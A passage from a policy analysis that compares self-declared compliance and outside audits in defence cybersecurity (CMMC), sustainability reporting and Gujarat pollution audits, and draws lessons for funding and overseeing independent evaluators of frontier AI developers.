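| 2020 | The Pentagon launches CMMC with five levels; an interim rule on assessing contractors takes effect on 30 November |
| November 2021 | The Pentagon cuts the levels to three and allows more self-assessment |
| December 2024 | The rule that establishes the revised programme takes effect |
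| 10 November 2025 | Phase 1 begins, with self-assessment as a condition of contracts |
| 10 November 2026 | Planned start of Phase 2, with outside certification; suspended |
| 2027 | Planned start of government certification at the highest level; suspended |
| 2028 | Planned full implementation; suspended |

Redesign and rulemaking took up most of the programme's first five years. Contractors objected to the complexity of the 2020 version and the cost of outside assessments. The strongest objections came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the industry. The Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021 but took two years to propose a rule for it and almost another year to make the rule final (Federal Register 2025). It then needed a second rule to put the requirements into contracts. Even if Phase 2 had begun on time, contractors would have spent ten years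 declaring their own compliance before most of them needed outside confirmation.

### Who checks each level

| Level | Information protected | Requirements | Who checks, as designed | What the Pentagon may require during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The company, every year | The same |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company, every three years; for defence-related CUI, an accredited assessor, every three years | The company's own assessment |
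| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 and 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years | Nothing at this level |

A higher CMMC level means stronger protections, like a higher ASL, and usually also a stricter check, like a higher AAL. AI proposals keep these two scales separate. The check varies within Level 2, where two companies with the same 110 protections can hold the same level although one has passed an outside assessment and the other has only assessed itself. A contractor's Level 2 status alone therefore doesn't show which kind of assessment it had.

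The accredited assessors are private firms that contractors hire. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit under contract with the Pentagon, accredits them, and each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment by the Pentagon's own centre. After passing an assessment, a contractor must affirm every year that it still complies, so even under the full programme the Pentagon would rely on the company's word between assessments.

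### How the score works

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much the gap could weaken its security. Because many requirements are worth more than one point, a company with very poor security can score below zero. A company can pass the programme's Level 2 with some gaps if it scores at least 88, which is 80% of the maximum. It then has 180 days to close them.

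Suppose one company fails 22 one-point requirements. It scores 110 − 22 = 88, the minimum needed to qualify. A second company fails only five requirements, but each is worth five points, so it scores 85 and falls short. Then suppose an assessor finds that the first company wrongly counted a five-point requirement as met. Its score drops to 83, and it no longer qualifies.

A single generous judgement can therefore decide whether a company is eligible for a contract, and there are many judgements to make because the 110 requirements break down into 320 points to check. A company near the threshold knows what score it needs, so it has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour, and it can do so without its staff thinking they have lied.

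### What outsiders found

According to GAO, the inspector general's 2019 audit found that contractors complied inconsistently. That was enough to show that the Pentagon couldn't rely on contractors' promises, but GAO's summary doesn't give the share of contractors that broke them. Any such rate would also depend on how the auditors chose the companies. If they visited the ones that worried them most, the rate would overstate how often contractors in general fail.

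The same caution will apply to future findings. During the suspension, the Pentagon plans to rely on self-assessments and "select" government-led assessments, according to *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Officials will probably find more violations per visit if they pick companies they suspect, but picking at random will show how far the self-reported scores can be trusted. They could do both, if they report the results separately.

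The Cyber AB (2026) makes the strongest published criticism of the self-reported scores in its response to the Pentagon's request for comments on reform. It calls self-assessment "a failed methodology" and says the Pentagon has empirical evidence that it doesn't work, but gives no figures showing how far off the scores were. The Cyber AB also has an obvious interest in the matter, since its purpose is to accredit assessors.

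The Cyber AB's account of its own experience is more informative. It has to meet the same 110 requirements as a Level 2 contractor. It assessed itself, paid for a practice assessment and then went through the real one by the Pentagon's centre. It reports that its self-assessments were less rigorous and less attentive to detail than the other two. It attributes this to a conflict of interest that any company would have, because managers may blame the same IT staff who look for gaps. The admission supports the organisation's case for outside assessment, so it isn't entirely against its interest. But its self-assessments fell short even though it knew the standard better than almost any contractor and had a strong reason to avoid embarrassment in front of the Pentagon.

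The Cyber AB mentions that some firms that applied to become accredited assessors also failed the Pentagon's assessment. Ordinary contractors, who have less expertise and no upcoming assessment, are unlikely to score themselves more accurately. All this points mainly to honest error and wishful thinking, which the incentive condition q·r·d·F > c leaves out.

### Who had been certified by late 2026

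Although Phase 2 never began, contractors could volunteer for Level 2 certification from early 2025, and many did so to be ready. Companies in the field have relayed The Cyber AB's counts, which rose quickly. By February 2026, assessors had issued 896 final certificates and 36 conditional ones, and another 110 assessments were in progress, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026). Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026) puts the total at 1,717 by the end of June, including a record 279 that month. In mid-August, The Cyber AB put the figure at about 2,000.

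That is about 1% of the Pentagon's suppliers, though many of the other 99% never handle CUI and wouldn't need a certificate. The certified companies chose to be assessed, presumably once they expected to pass, so their success is weak evidence of how the rest would do. Companies assess themselves at Level 1, so there are no outside certificates to count. It isn't clear from public statements up to November 2026 whether any company had passed Level 3. The Pentagon hadn't planned to phase in that requirement until 2027, and its programme offices now may not ask for it at all.

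### The warning about assessors

In its March 2026 report, GAO examined the Pentagon's plans for the programme, not contractors' security, and found that the plans covered six of the seven elements of a sound strategy. The missing element was a plan for factors outside the Pentagon's control, above all the risk that there would be too few private assessors. Officials told GAO that they hadn't documented such factors because they couldn't control them, and that senior leaders could waive the requirement if problems arose. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies comply. The Pentagon agreed to analyse these outside factors.

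Four months later, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, suspended Phase 2, citing "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" as one reason, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026). People who sell assessments and related services disagree. Summit 7 argued that assessors had spare capacity and that too few contractors were ready to be assessed. The number of accredited firms had risen from 92 in December 2025 to more than 110 by August, and the number of certified assessors from 633 to more than 1,100.

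Both sides may be right, since assessors could have had free time in June and still been unable to cope with a rush before November. Certificates last three years, so at June's record pace of 279 a month, assessors could keep about 10,000 companies certified at any one time (279 × 36). Whether that is enough depends on how many contractors handle defence-related CUI and how fast the number of assessors would have kept growing. The Cyber AB did not expect enough capacity until the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. A shortage of assessors could have justified a slower rollout, perhaps starting with the most sensitive contracts, but the Pentagon stopped requiring outside assessment altogether.

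### What the audit would have cost

The Pentagon's main argument was cost. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA 2026) estimates that a small firm's total compliance costs can reach about $593,800 per certification. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Davies called the costs prohibitive and said the bureaucracy was driving small businesses away from defence work.

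An assessment alone costs much less. In 2021, the Pentagon estimated that one would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The two estimates come from different agencies and years, but if they are even roughly comparable, at least four-fifths of the higher figure is for something other than the assessment, and much of that must be the cost of putting the security measures in place. But contractors had been required to have those measures since 2016 and had been declaring that they did, so a company that had told the truth would already have paid for most of them. The size of the higher figure therefore partly reflects how many declarations were untrue.

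Certification does require some work that adds little security. The Cyber AB admits that it wrote policies in a particular wording and format because it had been strongly advised to do so to pass, and that the effort was out of proportion to the benefit. Companies preparing for an assessment write a lot of documents because assessors can check documents more easily than habits.

MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* covers a House hearing on 18 November, where Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said he had been quoted almost $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever was needed to pass. He and other witnesses wanted the Pentagon to stop marking information as CUI when it doesn't need protection, because each unnecessary mark can bring another company under the full set of requirements. Lattie didn't ask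 for lower standards. According to him, the Pentagon's reform task force thought clearer marking had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). It is surprising that support wasn't higher, since the request went to the companies that would have had to pay for certification. Davies also wants a programme that depends less on how a company looks on the day of the assessment. That is a reasonable criticism of a check done every three years, but self-assessment at the same interval has the same weakness.

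### After the suspension

Besides postponing the start date, the Pentagon is requiring officials to remove outside certification from solicitations that already include it, and from existing contracts when they next amend them, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026). Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and score themselves. The task force had 60 days to report, and by late October it had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Outside certification had not been restored by the time of the November hearing.

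The companies that took the deadline seriously lost the most from this. Suppose preparing would cost two contractors $200,000 each. One spent the money in 2025 to be ready for November 2026, and the other waited to see whether the Pentagon would enforce the deadline. Both can now bid for the same contracts, but the second still has its $200,000. If the Pentagon announces a new date, more contractors will probably wait. The Cyber AB has asked the Pentagon to ensure that existing certificates keep some value under whatever programme comes next, which would at least avoid punishing the companies that prepared.

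### Penalties for false claims

Contractors that misreport their security can still be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the federal government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Private citizens, including employees, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes the allegations. Between January 2018 and October 2024, the companies allegedly claimed payment under Army, Missile Defense Agency and NASA contracts while knowing that they didn't meet the security requirements. They allegedly went for long periods without a *system security plan*, the basic document in which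 a company describes its systems and how it protects them. They also allegedly stored protected information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard, and submitted inaccurate assessments of their own security. The settlement doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

The government didn't have to show that anyone had stolen data, because the untrue claim was enough. The case reached back almost seven years, whereas the first Illinois audit of AI developers may cover less than one. The sum is 13 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53. A contractor that inflates its score therefore risks a serious loss, but only if somebody finds out. The Cyber AB argues, plausibly, that self-assessment failed despite the Act. A company can go for years without a security plan if nobody asks to see it, and the Pentagon has just stopped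 requiring the outside assessor who would have asked.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both defence contracting and frontier AI, companies declare their compliance first, the audit comes later, and there are too few auditors. But CMMC should have been much easier to carry out than an audit of a frontier AI developer. A federal agency wrote and published the requirements, so contractors can't change them when they become inconvenient. Assessors can check specific practices, such as whether a contractor uses multi-factor authentication, without having to decide what "sufficiently minimized" means. They have certified about 2,000 companies, while nobody has yet completed a full compliance review of a leading AI developer.

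A fixed list has the drawback of going out of date. NIST published a new version of its standard in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one, from 2020. Officials told GAO that once the Pentagon adopts the new version, updating the training and exams for assessors could take up to a year. That delay is tolerable for passwords and access controls, but a list of AI safeguards from 2020 would have been useless by 2026. This supports Illinois's choice to have auditors check companies against their own frameworks.

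The Pentagon is also an unusually powerful customer. It can refuse contracts to companies without a certificate, and it has its own reasons to check, because any stolen drawings would be of its own weapons. Most people whom a misused AI model could harm have no contract to withhold. But the Pentagon's power is limited by its need for suppliers. It dropped the audit when it seemed that strict enforcement would drive many of them away. A government that came to depend on a few AI developers would face the same difficulty, with fewer alternatives.

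AI regulators would have far fewer companies to deal with than the Pentagon does. A few capable audit teams could cover the dozen or so developers with published frameworks, although each team would need much rarer skills than a CMMC assessor. The cost to small firms, which was the Pentagon's main reason for stopping, would hardly matter because the state laws place their main duties on large developers.

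The audits in Illinois may also be harder to cancel. The Pentagon's chief information officer suspended Phase 2 with a memo, though it had taken years of rulemaking to set up. The Illinois audit date is in the Act itself, so state officials would need the legislature to vote to drop it.

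## Sustainability reports and their levels of assurance

Like the US government, the EU has retreated from a planned audit. In a *sustainability report*, a company describes its effects on the environment and on people. For years, most companies published these reports voluntarily, and many graded their own. The EU and California later made reporting compulsory for large companies and planned outside checks in two steps, with limited assurance first and the more thorough reasonable assurance a few years later. The EU abolished the second step in February 2026, while California still plans it for 2030.

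### Grades for how much a company disclosed

Most of the largest companies have followed guidelines from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), a nonprofit. Under the 2006 version, a company could give its report an *application level* of A, B or C, depending on how many standard indicators it covered. One indicator was the number of significant spills.

| Level | What the report had to cover |
|---|---|
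| C | At least 10 indicators, with at least one each on economic, environmental and social matters |
| B | At least 20 indicators, spread over six areas including human rights and labour, and how the company managed each area |
| A | Every core indicator and every indicator for the company's industry, or a reason for leaving one out, and how the company managed each area |

Companies declared their own level and could also ask GRI or another outsider to confirm that the report covered what the level required. A plus sign, as in A+, meant that the company had obtained external assurance, but it didn't indicate how thorough the assurance was.

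The letter grade measured how much a company disclosed, not how well it performed. Boiral (2013) notes in *Sustainability reports as simulacra* that the Brazilian oil company Petrobras reported 86 spills in 2007, more than the year before. Its report received an A+. A company with no spills could have received a C if it had disclosed little else. A reader who saw an A on the cover could easily have mistaken it for a safety rating.

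GRI abandoned the letters in 2013 because many readers thought they rated the quality of the report or the company's conduct. A company that meets certain requirements can now say that it reports "in accordance with" GRI's current standards. GRI doesn't verify what companies disclose or judge its quality, so the claim is still a self-declaration unless the company hires someone to check it.

Companies also overstated what they had disclosed. Baker, in *That companies are making false sustainability claims isn’t the scandal*, relays research from Vienna on reports that followed GRI's guidelines. It found that 86% of companies claimed to cover the main workforce indicators, but only 11% covered them in full. Baker complains that nobody had noticed, though anyone could have caught this by comparing the report with the guidelines, without access to the company.

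### What the top-graded reports left out

Finding what a report omits takes more work. Boiral did this for the 23 energy and mining companies on GRI's list with an A or A+ report for 2007. Five researchers searched newspapers, government documents and the websites of campaign groups for damaging events that year, such as spills, explosions and conflicts with local residents. An event counted only if it fell under one of GRI's indicators, rested on specific, documented facts, and appeared in at least two independent sources. The researchers found 116 events and then looked for each one in the companies' reports, which totalled about 2,700 pages.

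The companies clearly reported only 10% of the events. They left out 54% completely and described the rest so vaguely or selectively that a reader would have struggled to recognise the problem. BP plainly disclosed a $12 million fine in Alaska. Residents near Teck Cominco's Red Dog mine, also in Alaska, had announced that they would sue the company over more than 770 alleged violations of environmental rules. The company's report didn't explicitly mention the alleged violations or the planned lawsuit. Instead, the company said that 99.9% of the mine's officially recorded toxic releases were piles of rock that it managed responsibly on site, which may have been a fair point about the statistic.

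All these events were already public, so the companies couldn't have left them out to keep them secret. They would presumably have been even less willing to report a problem no journalist had found.

The study has several limits. Some of the events were unproven accusations, which a company might avoid discussing on legal advice, though under GRI's principles it was supposed to respond to its critics' reasonable concerns. The study covered only two industries, both with serious environmental problems, in a single year. Its results show that an A didn't guarantee a complete report, but not whether A reports were more complete than others, because it didn't examine any reports graded B or C.

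Just over four-fifths of the reports had a plus, and Boiral concludes that the assurance was less reliable than companies claimed. A more charitable explanation is that the assurers did what the companies had hired them to do. An assurer who has agreed to check the figures for injuries and water use has no particular reason to look for lawsuits. Her conclusion could be correct for those figures and still mislead someone who thought it covered the whole report. The AAL proposal calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error.

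That explanation works less well for a later study of greenhouse gas reporting, because an assurer can check emissions. *GHG Reporting and Impression Management* (Talbot and Boiral, 2018) examined reports by 21 energy companies over five years, again with grades of A or A+. Outsiders had audited 93 of the reports, and 86 of those departed significantly from GRI's standards. This is strong evidence that an audited report could still be poor, but weaker evidence that the audits achieved nothing, because the sample contains at most 12 unaudited annual reports for comparison, and those might have been worse.

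### Does assurance improve reports, or do better reporters buy it?

In 2009, Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua reported that, among 2,113 companies from 31 countries, those with more need to build credibility and reputation were more likely to have their reports assured. Michelon, Pilonato and Ricceri reported in 2015 that assurance was not, on average, associated with better disclosure. Readers still seem to value it. In a 2009 experiment by Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, participants found assured reports more reliable, and had more confidence in them when a leading accounting firm provided reasonable assurance. If all three findings hold generally, assurance may raise readers' trust by more than the reports deserve.

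It's hard to measure the effect of assurance by comparing companies that buy it with companies that don't, because companies choose whether to buy it. Suppose there are 100 companies, of which 50 are careful and disclose 60% of their bad news, and 50 are careless and disclose 10%. Assurance has no effect on what any of them disclose, but 40 of the careful companies buy it and only 10 of the careless ones do. The assured companies will then disclose 50% of their bad news on average, and the others 20%. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly attribute the 30-point difference to assurance.

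The bias can also run the other way. If companies with a poor record buy assurance to repair their image, assured reports could look no better than the rest even though assurance had improved them. Boiral describes a long dispute among researchers over whether companies with good records to advertise disclose more than those with bad records to defend. Both motives probably exist, so the direction of the bias is likely to vary between industries.

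A reader deciding whether to trust a particular company may not care why assured reports are better. In the example, 80% of assured companies are careful, compared with 50% of all companies, so assurance is informative even though it changes nothing. A legislature has to care why, because if it made all 100 companies buy the same assurance, having it would no longer distinguish the careful ones. The public would then benefit only if the checking itself improved the reports or exposed bad ones. Similarly, a frontier AI developer may reveal something about itself by inviting assessors in voluntarily, but not by submitting to an audit that the law requires of everyone.

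### One emissions figure, checked twice

How much assurance can improve a report depends on what the assurer does. Suppose a company reports that its ten factories emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning natural gas. To get this figure, it added up the gas each factory used, 50 million cubic metres, and multiplied by 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per cubic metre. But it forgot an eleventh factory, bought that spring, which emitted 8,000 tonnes. The omission is material because it equals 8% of the reported figure, and the assurer treats any error above 5% as material.

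For limited assurance, she mostly asks questions and looks for anything odd. She has staff explain how they collected the data, checks the multiplication, and confirms that 2 kilograms is a sensible factor. She also compares the total of 100,000 tonnes with the previous year's 98,000. Production at the ten factories has risen by 2% since then, so the total is about what she expects. She reports that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Her statement is true, even though the figure is off by 8,000 tonnes. She might have learned of the eleventh factory by asking about recent purchases, but she saw nothing in the numbers that gave her a reason to.

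For reasonable assurance, she gathers evidence of her own. She visits several factories, compares their meter readings with the gas supplier's invoices, and checks that someone has calibrated the meters. She traces individual readings through the company's spreadsheets to the final total and tests who can change them along the way. She also compares the list of factories with the company's property records and gas contracts, and so finds the missing one. The company corrects the figure to 108,000 tonnes, and she concludes that the new figure is materially correct. If the company had refused, she would have had to say that the original figure was materially wrong.

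In either case, she doesn't judge whether 108,000 tonnes is too much. She also relies on records from outsiders, such as the gas supplier, who have no reason to help the company understate its emissions. An auditor of a frontier AI developer will often have only the developer's own logs.

### The step Europe removed

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 planned for both limited and reasonable assurance. Companies had to obtain limited assurance from the start, and the first large ones reported in 2025 on 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was to adopt a common standard for limited assurance by 1 October 2026. The directive also set a legal deadline of 1 October 2028 for the Commission to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, conditional on an assessment of whether this was feasible for auditors and companies.

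The EU dropped its requirement to adopt reasonable assurance standards for sustainability reports in Omnibus I, a package of changes meant to simplify EU rules. The Commission presented its proposal on 26 February 2025, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026). The final law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), followed a year later. The one reason the directive gives for dropping the requirement is to avoid raising companies' assurance costs. Limited assurance remains compulsory, as Accountancy Europe (2026) confirms, but the deadline for its common standard moved to 1 July 2027. Until the Commission adopts that standard, member states may apply their own, according to Better Regulation's *Article 26a Assurance standards for sustainability reporting*.

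Reasonable assurance costs more, as the extra site visits and record checks in the example suggest. But the same directive cut the number of companies that have to report to those with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, which it describes as the companies "most able to absorb the costs" of reporting. The cost argument was much stronger for the smaller companies it exempted. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* explains that companies that had to report from the 2024 financial year, but no longer meet the thresholds, are exempt for 2025 and 2026.

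When the Commission proposed giving up reasonable assurance, it had little evidence of how well limited assurance was working, because companies first reported under the directive that same year. Companies had complained about the assurers' work, and the directive acknowledges that the lack of a common standard contributed to these problems. This was a good reason to finish the first standard before starting the second, and the EU could have postponed the 2028 date to allow for that, as it did with the date for limited assurance. It removed the requirement instead, so restoring it would take new legislation.

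The new directive allows companies to leave trade secrets, classified material and some commercially damaging information out of their reports, but makes these omissions "subject to assurance". This may interest people who design AI audits, because it gives an outsider a role in checking what the public can't see.

### California's date of 2030

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, is easy to confuse with its AI law, SB 53. It covers companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion. They must report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and eventually those of their suppliers and customers (Scope 3). Mondaq's *California SB 253* gives the timetable for assurance, which is easiest to follow next to the EU's:

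| Step | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Limited assurance | Compulsory from the first reports; common standard postponed from October 2026 to July 2027 | Due in 2026 under the law, but not enforced until 2027 |
| Reasonable assurance | Standards planned for October 2028; dropped in February 2026 | Due in 2030 for Scope 1 and 2 |

As a first step, California's law requires limited assurance from 2026, but the California Air Resources Board, which enforces it, accepted that year's reports even without assurance, according to Mondaq's *The California Air Resources Board Launches Voluntary Reporting Platform* (2026). A company that hadn't been collecting emissions data in December 2024 could file a statement saying so instead of a report. Mayer Brown's *California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the board also moved the first deadline from August to 10 November. It had approved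 a set of rules in February and then withdrawn them for revision.

The 2030 step could still happen despite these delays. A first year without assurance lets companies set up their data collection before paying someone to check it, and some commenters had warned the board of a bottleneck in verification, according to Roberts and Cook. But the board has yet to write the detailed rules for 2030, and BDO's *California Rulemakers Provide Updates on Senate Bills (SB) 253 & 261* says the rules the board is drafting for 2027 won't cover them. The EU's second step was also about two and a half years away when the EU removed it.

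The courts may remove California's 2030 assurance requirement before it takes effect. Business groups argue that SB 253 and a companion law, SB 261, violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court allowed the Scope 1 and 2 requirements to continue but found the Scope 3 requirements probably unconstitutional. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirements can be separated from the rest. If they can't, California will probably be unable to enforce any of SB 253, including the assurance requirement.

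The court accepted that the state can require companies to report their past emissions, which are facts about their own operations. It objected to SB 261, which would require companies to publish assessments of their financial risks from climate change, because these involve predictions and value judgements on a contested subject. An AI developer might argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is more like these assessments than like an emissions report. The ruling is preliminary, and a court could well treat a danger to the public differently from a risk to investors. Still, a requirement to report which tests a company ran, and when, looks easier to defend than a requirement to publish its opinion of the danger.

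If SB 253 survives, it could help answer the question that voluntary assurance leaves open. The board aims to publish the first year's results by early February 2027, according to Legal 500's *SB 253 Is Official* (2026). Some companies will have had their 2026 figures assured and others won't, but all are due to need limited assurance in 2027. If the companies new to assurance then correct their figures much more often than the rest, the checking is probably responsible, although they may also just be getting better with practice.

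Moving to reasonable assurance could also expose older mistakes. Suppose the company in the earlier example reports 100,000 tonnes every year until 2029, and the assurer finds the eleventh factory in 2030. The figure jumps to 108,000 although nothing at the factories has changed, and the company has to explain why. An emissions audit can therefore reveal errors in earlier years that it doesn't formally cover, because the same factories are still burning gas. An AI auditor who arrives in 2028 is less likely to find earlier mistakes, because retesting a model won't show how its developer tested it in 2026.

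## Pollution audits in Gujarat and the question of who pays the auditor

A company that wants assurance for its sustainability report chooses and pays the assurer. AI developers will likewise choose and pay their auditors when audits begin in Illinois in 2028. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how this arrangement can affect an audit. Researchers compared auditors' pollution readings with a second set from the same factories.

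### How plants bought clean reports

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996 because the pollution regulator's own inspections seemed to be failing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that each plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

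Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 per audit on average (then roughly $480), so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

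The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009, the researchers and the regulator moved 233 of them, chosen at random, to a reformed system for two years. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use her.
2. A central pool paid her a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
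3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

At that rate, if an auditor invented five readings, there would be about a 67% chance that the colleges re-checked at least one of them (1 − 0.8⁵).

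### What a clean report was worth

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The worst results were for particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

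A clean report was therefore almost no evidence that a plant complied. Out of 100 readings, 41 were actually within the limit, but auditors reported 93 as clean. Even if those 93 included all 41, a clean report would raise the chance that a plant complied from 41% to only 44% (41 of 93). Auditors must have passed at least 52 of the 59 excessive readings, or 88%, which is more than the 80% of non-compliant developers passed by the hypothetical lenient auditor in the first section.

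Particulates are only one pollutant, and the researchers didn't choose these plants entirely at random, because they wanted to cover auditors who worked under both systems. Plants also knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters properly that day. But this wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just below the limit. The results for all pollutants together are less extreme, and they also show the effect of the reform:

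| All pollutants, end of second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reading reported as clean really was, at most | 66% | 92% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors don't seem to explain the drop, since 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firms reported more breaches at the plants that couldn't dismiss them. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the reformed system put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

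### Cleaner water, but only from the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, a survey found that pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in wastewater. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

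The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the ones furthest above it. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator cut off a plant's power or threatened to close it in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. In the earlier condition q·r·d·F > c, honest auditors raised d, the chance of detection, for every plant, but the penalty F was large enough to matter only for the worst polluters.

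Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes a similar point about AI. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Even a legal duty to be audited was not enough in Gujarat, where roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it.

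### A package of four reforms

Every reformed plant got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If higher pay had been the only change, auditors could have pocketed the extra money. If the colleges had re-checked readings and nothing else had changed, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor. And if auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

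Two comparisons give clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling until pay for accuracy began, then jumped. Under the usual system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently re-checked one of their plants. But the researchers didn't randomise either comparison. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people re-checking them.

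The result is therefore good evidence that letting a client choose and pay its auditor can ruin an audit, at least where nobody checks the auditor's work. It is weaker evidence that changing who pays would be enough to fix the problem, and changing who pays is the only one of the four changes that any frontier AI evaluator has made so far.

### Who pays frontier AI evaluators

METR has gone furthest by refusing payment from developers, including for its review of the Hugging Face attack. According to METR, its donors include foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns some income from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to donations from employees of AI companies, with some limits, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules them out.

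By contrast, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, because it wants evaluation to grow into a normal industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, and anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it. These rules prevent the crudest kind of bribe, but even without such a fee, an auditor in Gujarat had reason to favour a plant if she wanted it to hire her again the next year.

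Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty, also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a comparable position when it audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie use that case as a warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), and add that assessors may still own shares from an earlier job at an AI company or hope for a job there next.

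Refusing developers' money removes one source of pressure, but METR acknowledges that it still has reason to stay on good terms with them. Developers also control how much access and time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days with its model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator with plenty of donors can refuse bad terms, but then the model may go untested.

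There aren't many other evaluators to ask. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that the talent exists, citing METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security companies and the big audit firms, and that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards their work. But they also say that most of the expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the developers, and Barnes named hiring as METR's central constraint, partly because AI companies pay so much. A guaranteed market would help evaluators compete for staff, but it wouldn't produce experienced people by the following year.

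### Licensed private verifiers

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for a market in independent AI verification and takes no corporate donations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a plan in which the government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license competing private organisations to verify them. Developers that opted in would gain a trusted certificate and more legal certainty. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed something similar in 2023.

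The argument for private verifiers is that governments are too slow and lack the technical skill, while developers can't be expected to judge themselves. Verifiers could improve their tests as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. Freedman and Hadfield think insurers could also start covering catastrophic AI risks if they had an independent assessment to rely on.

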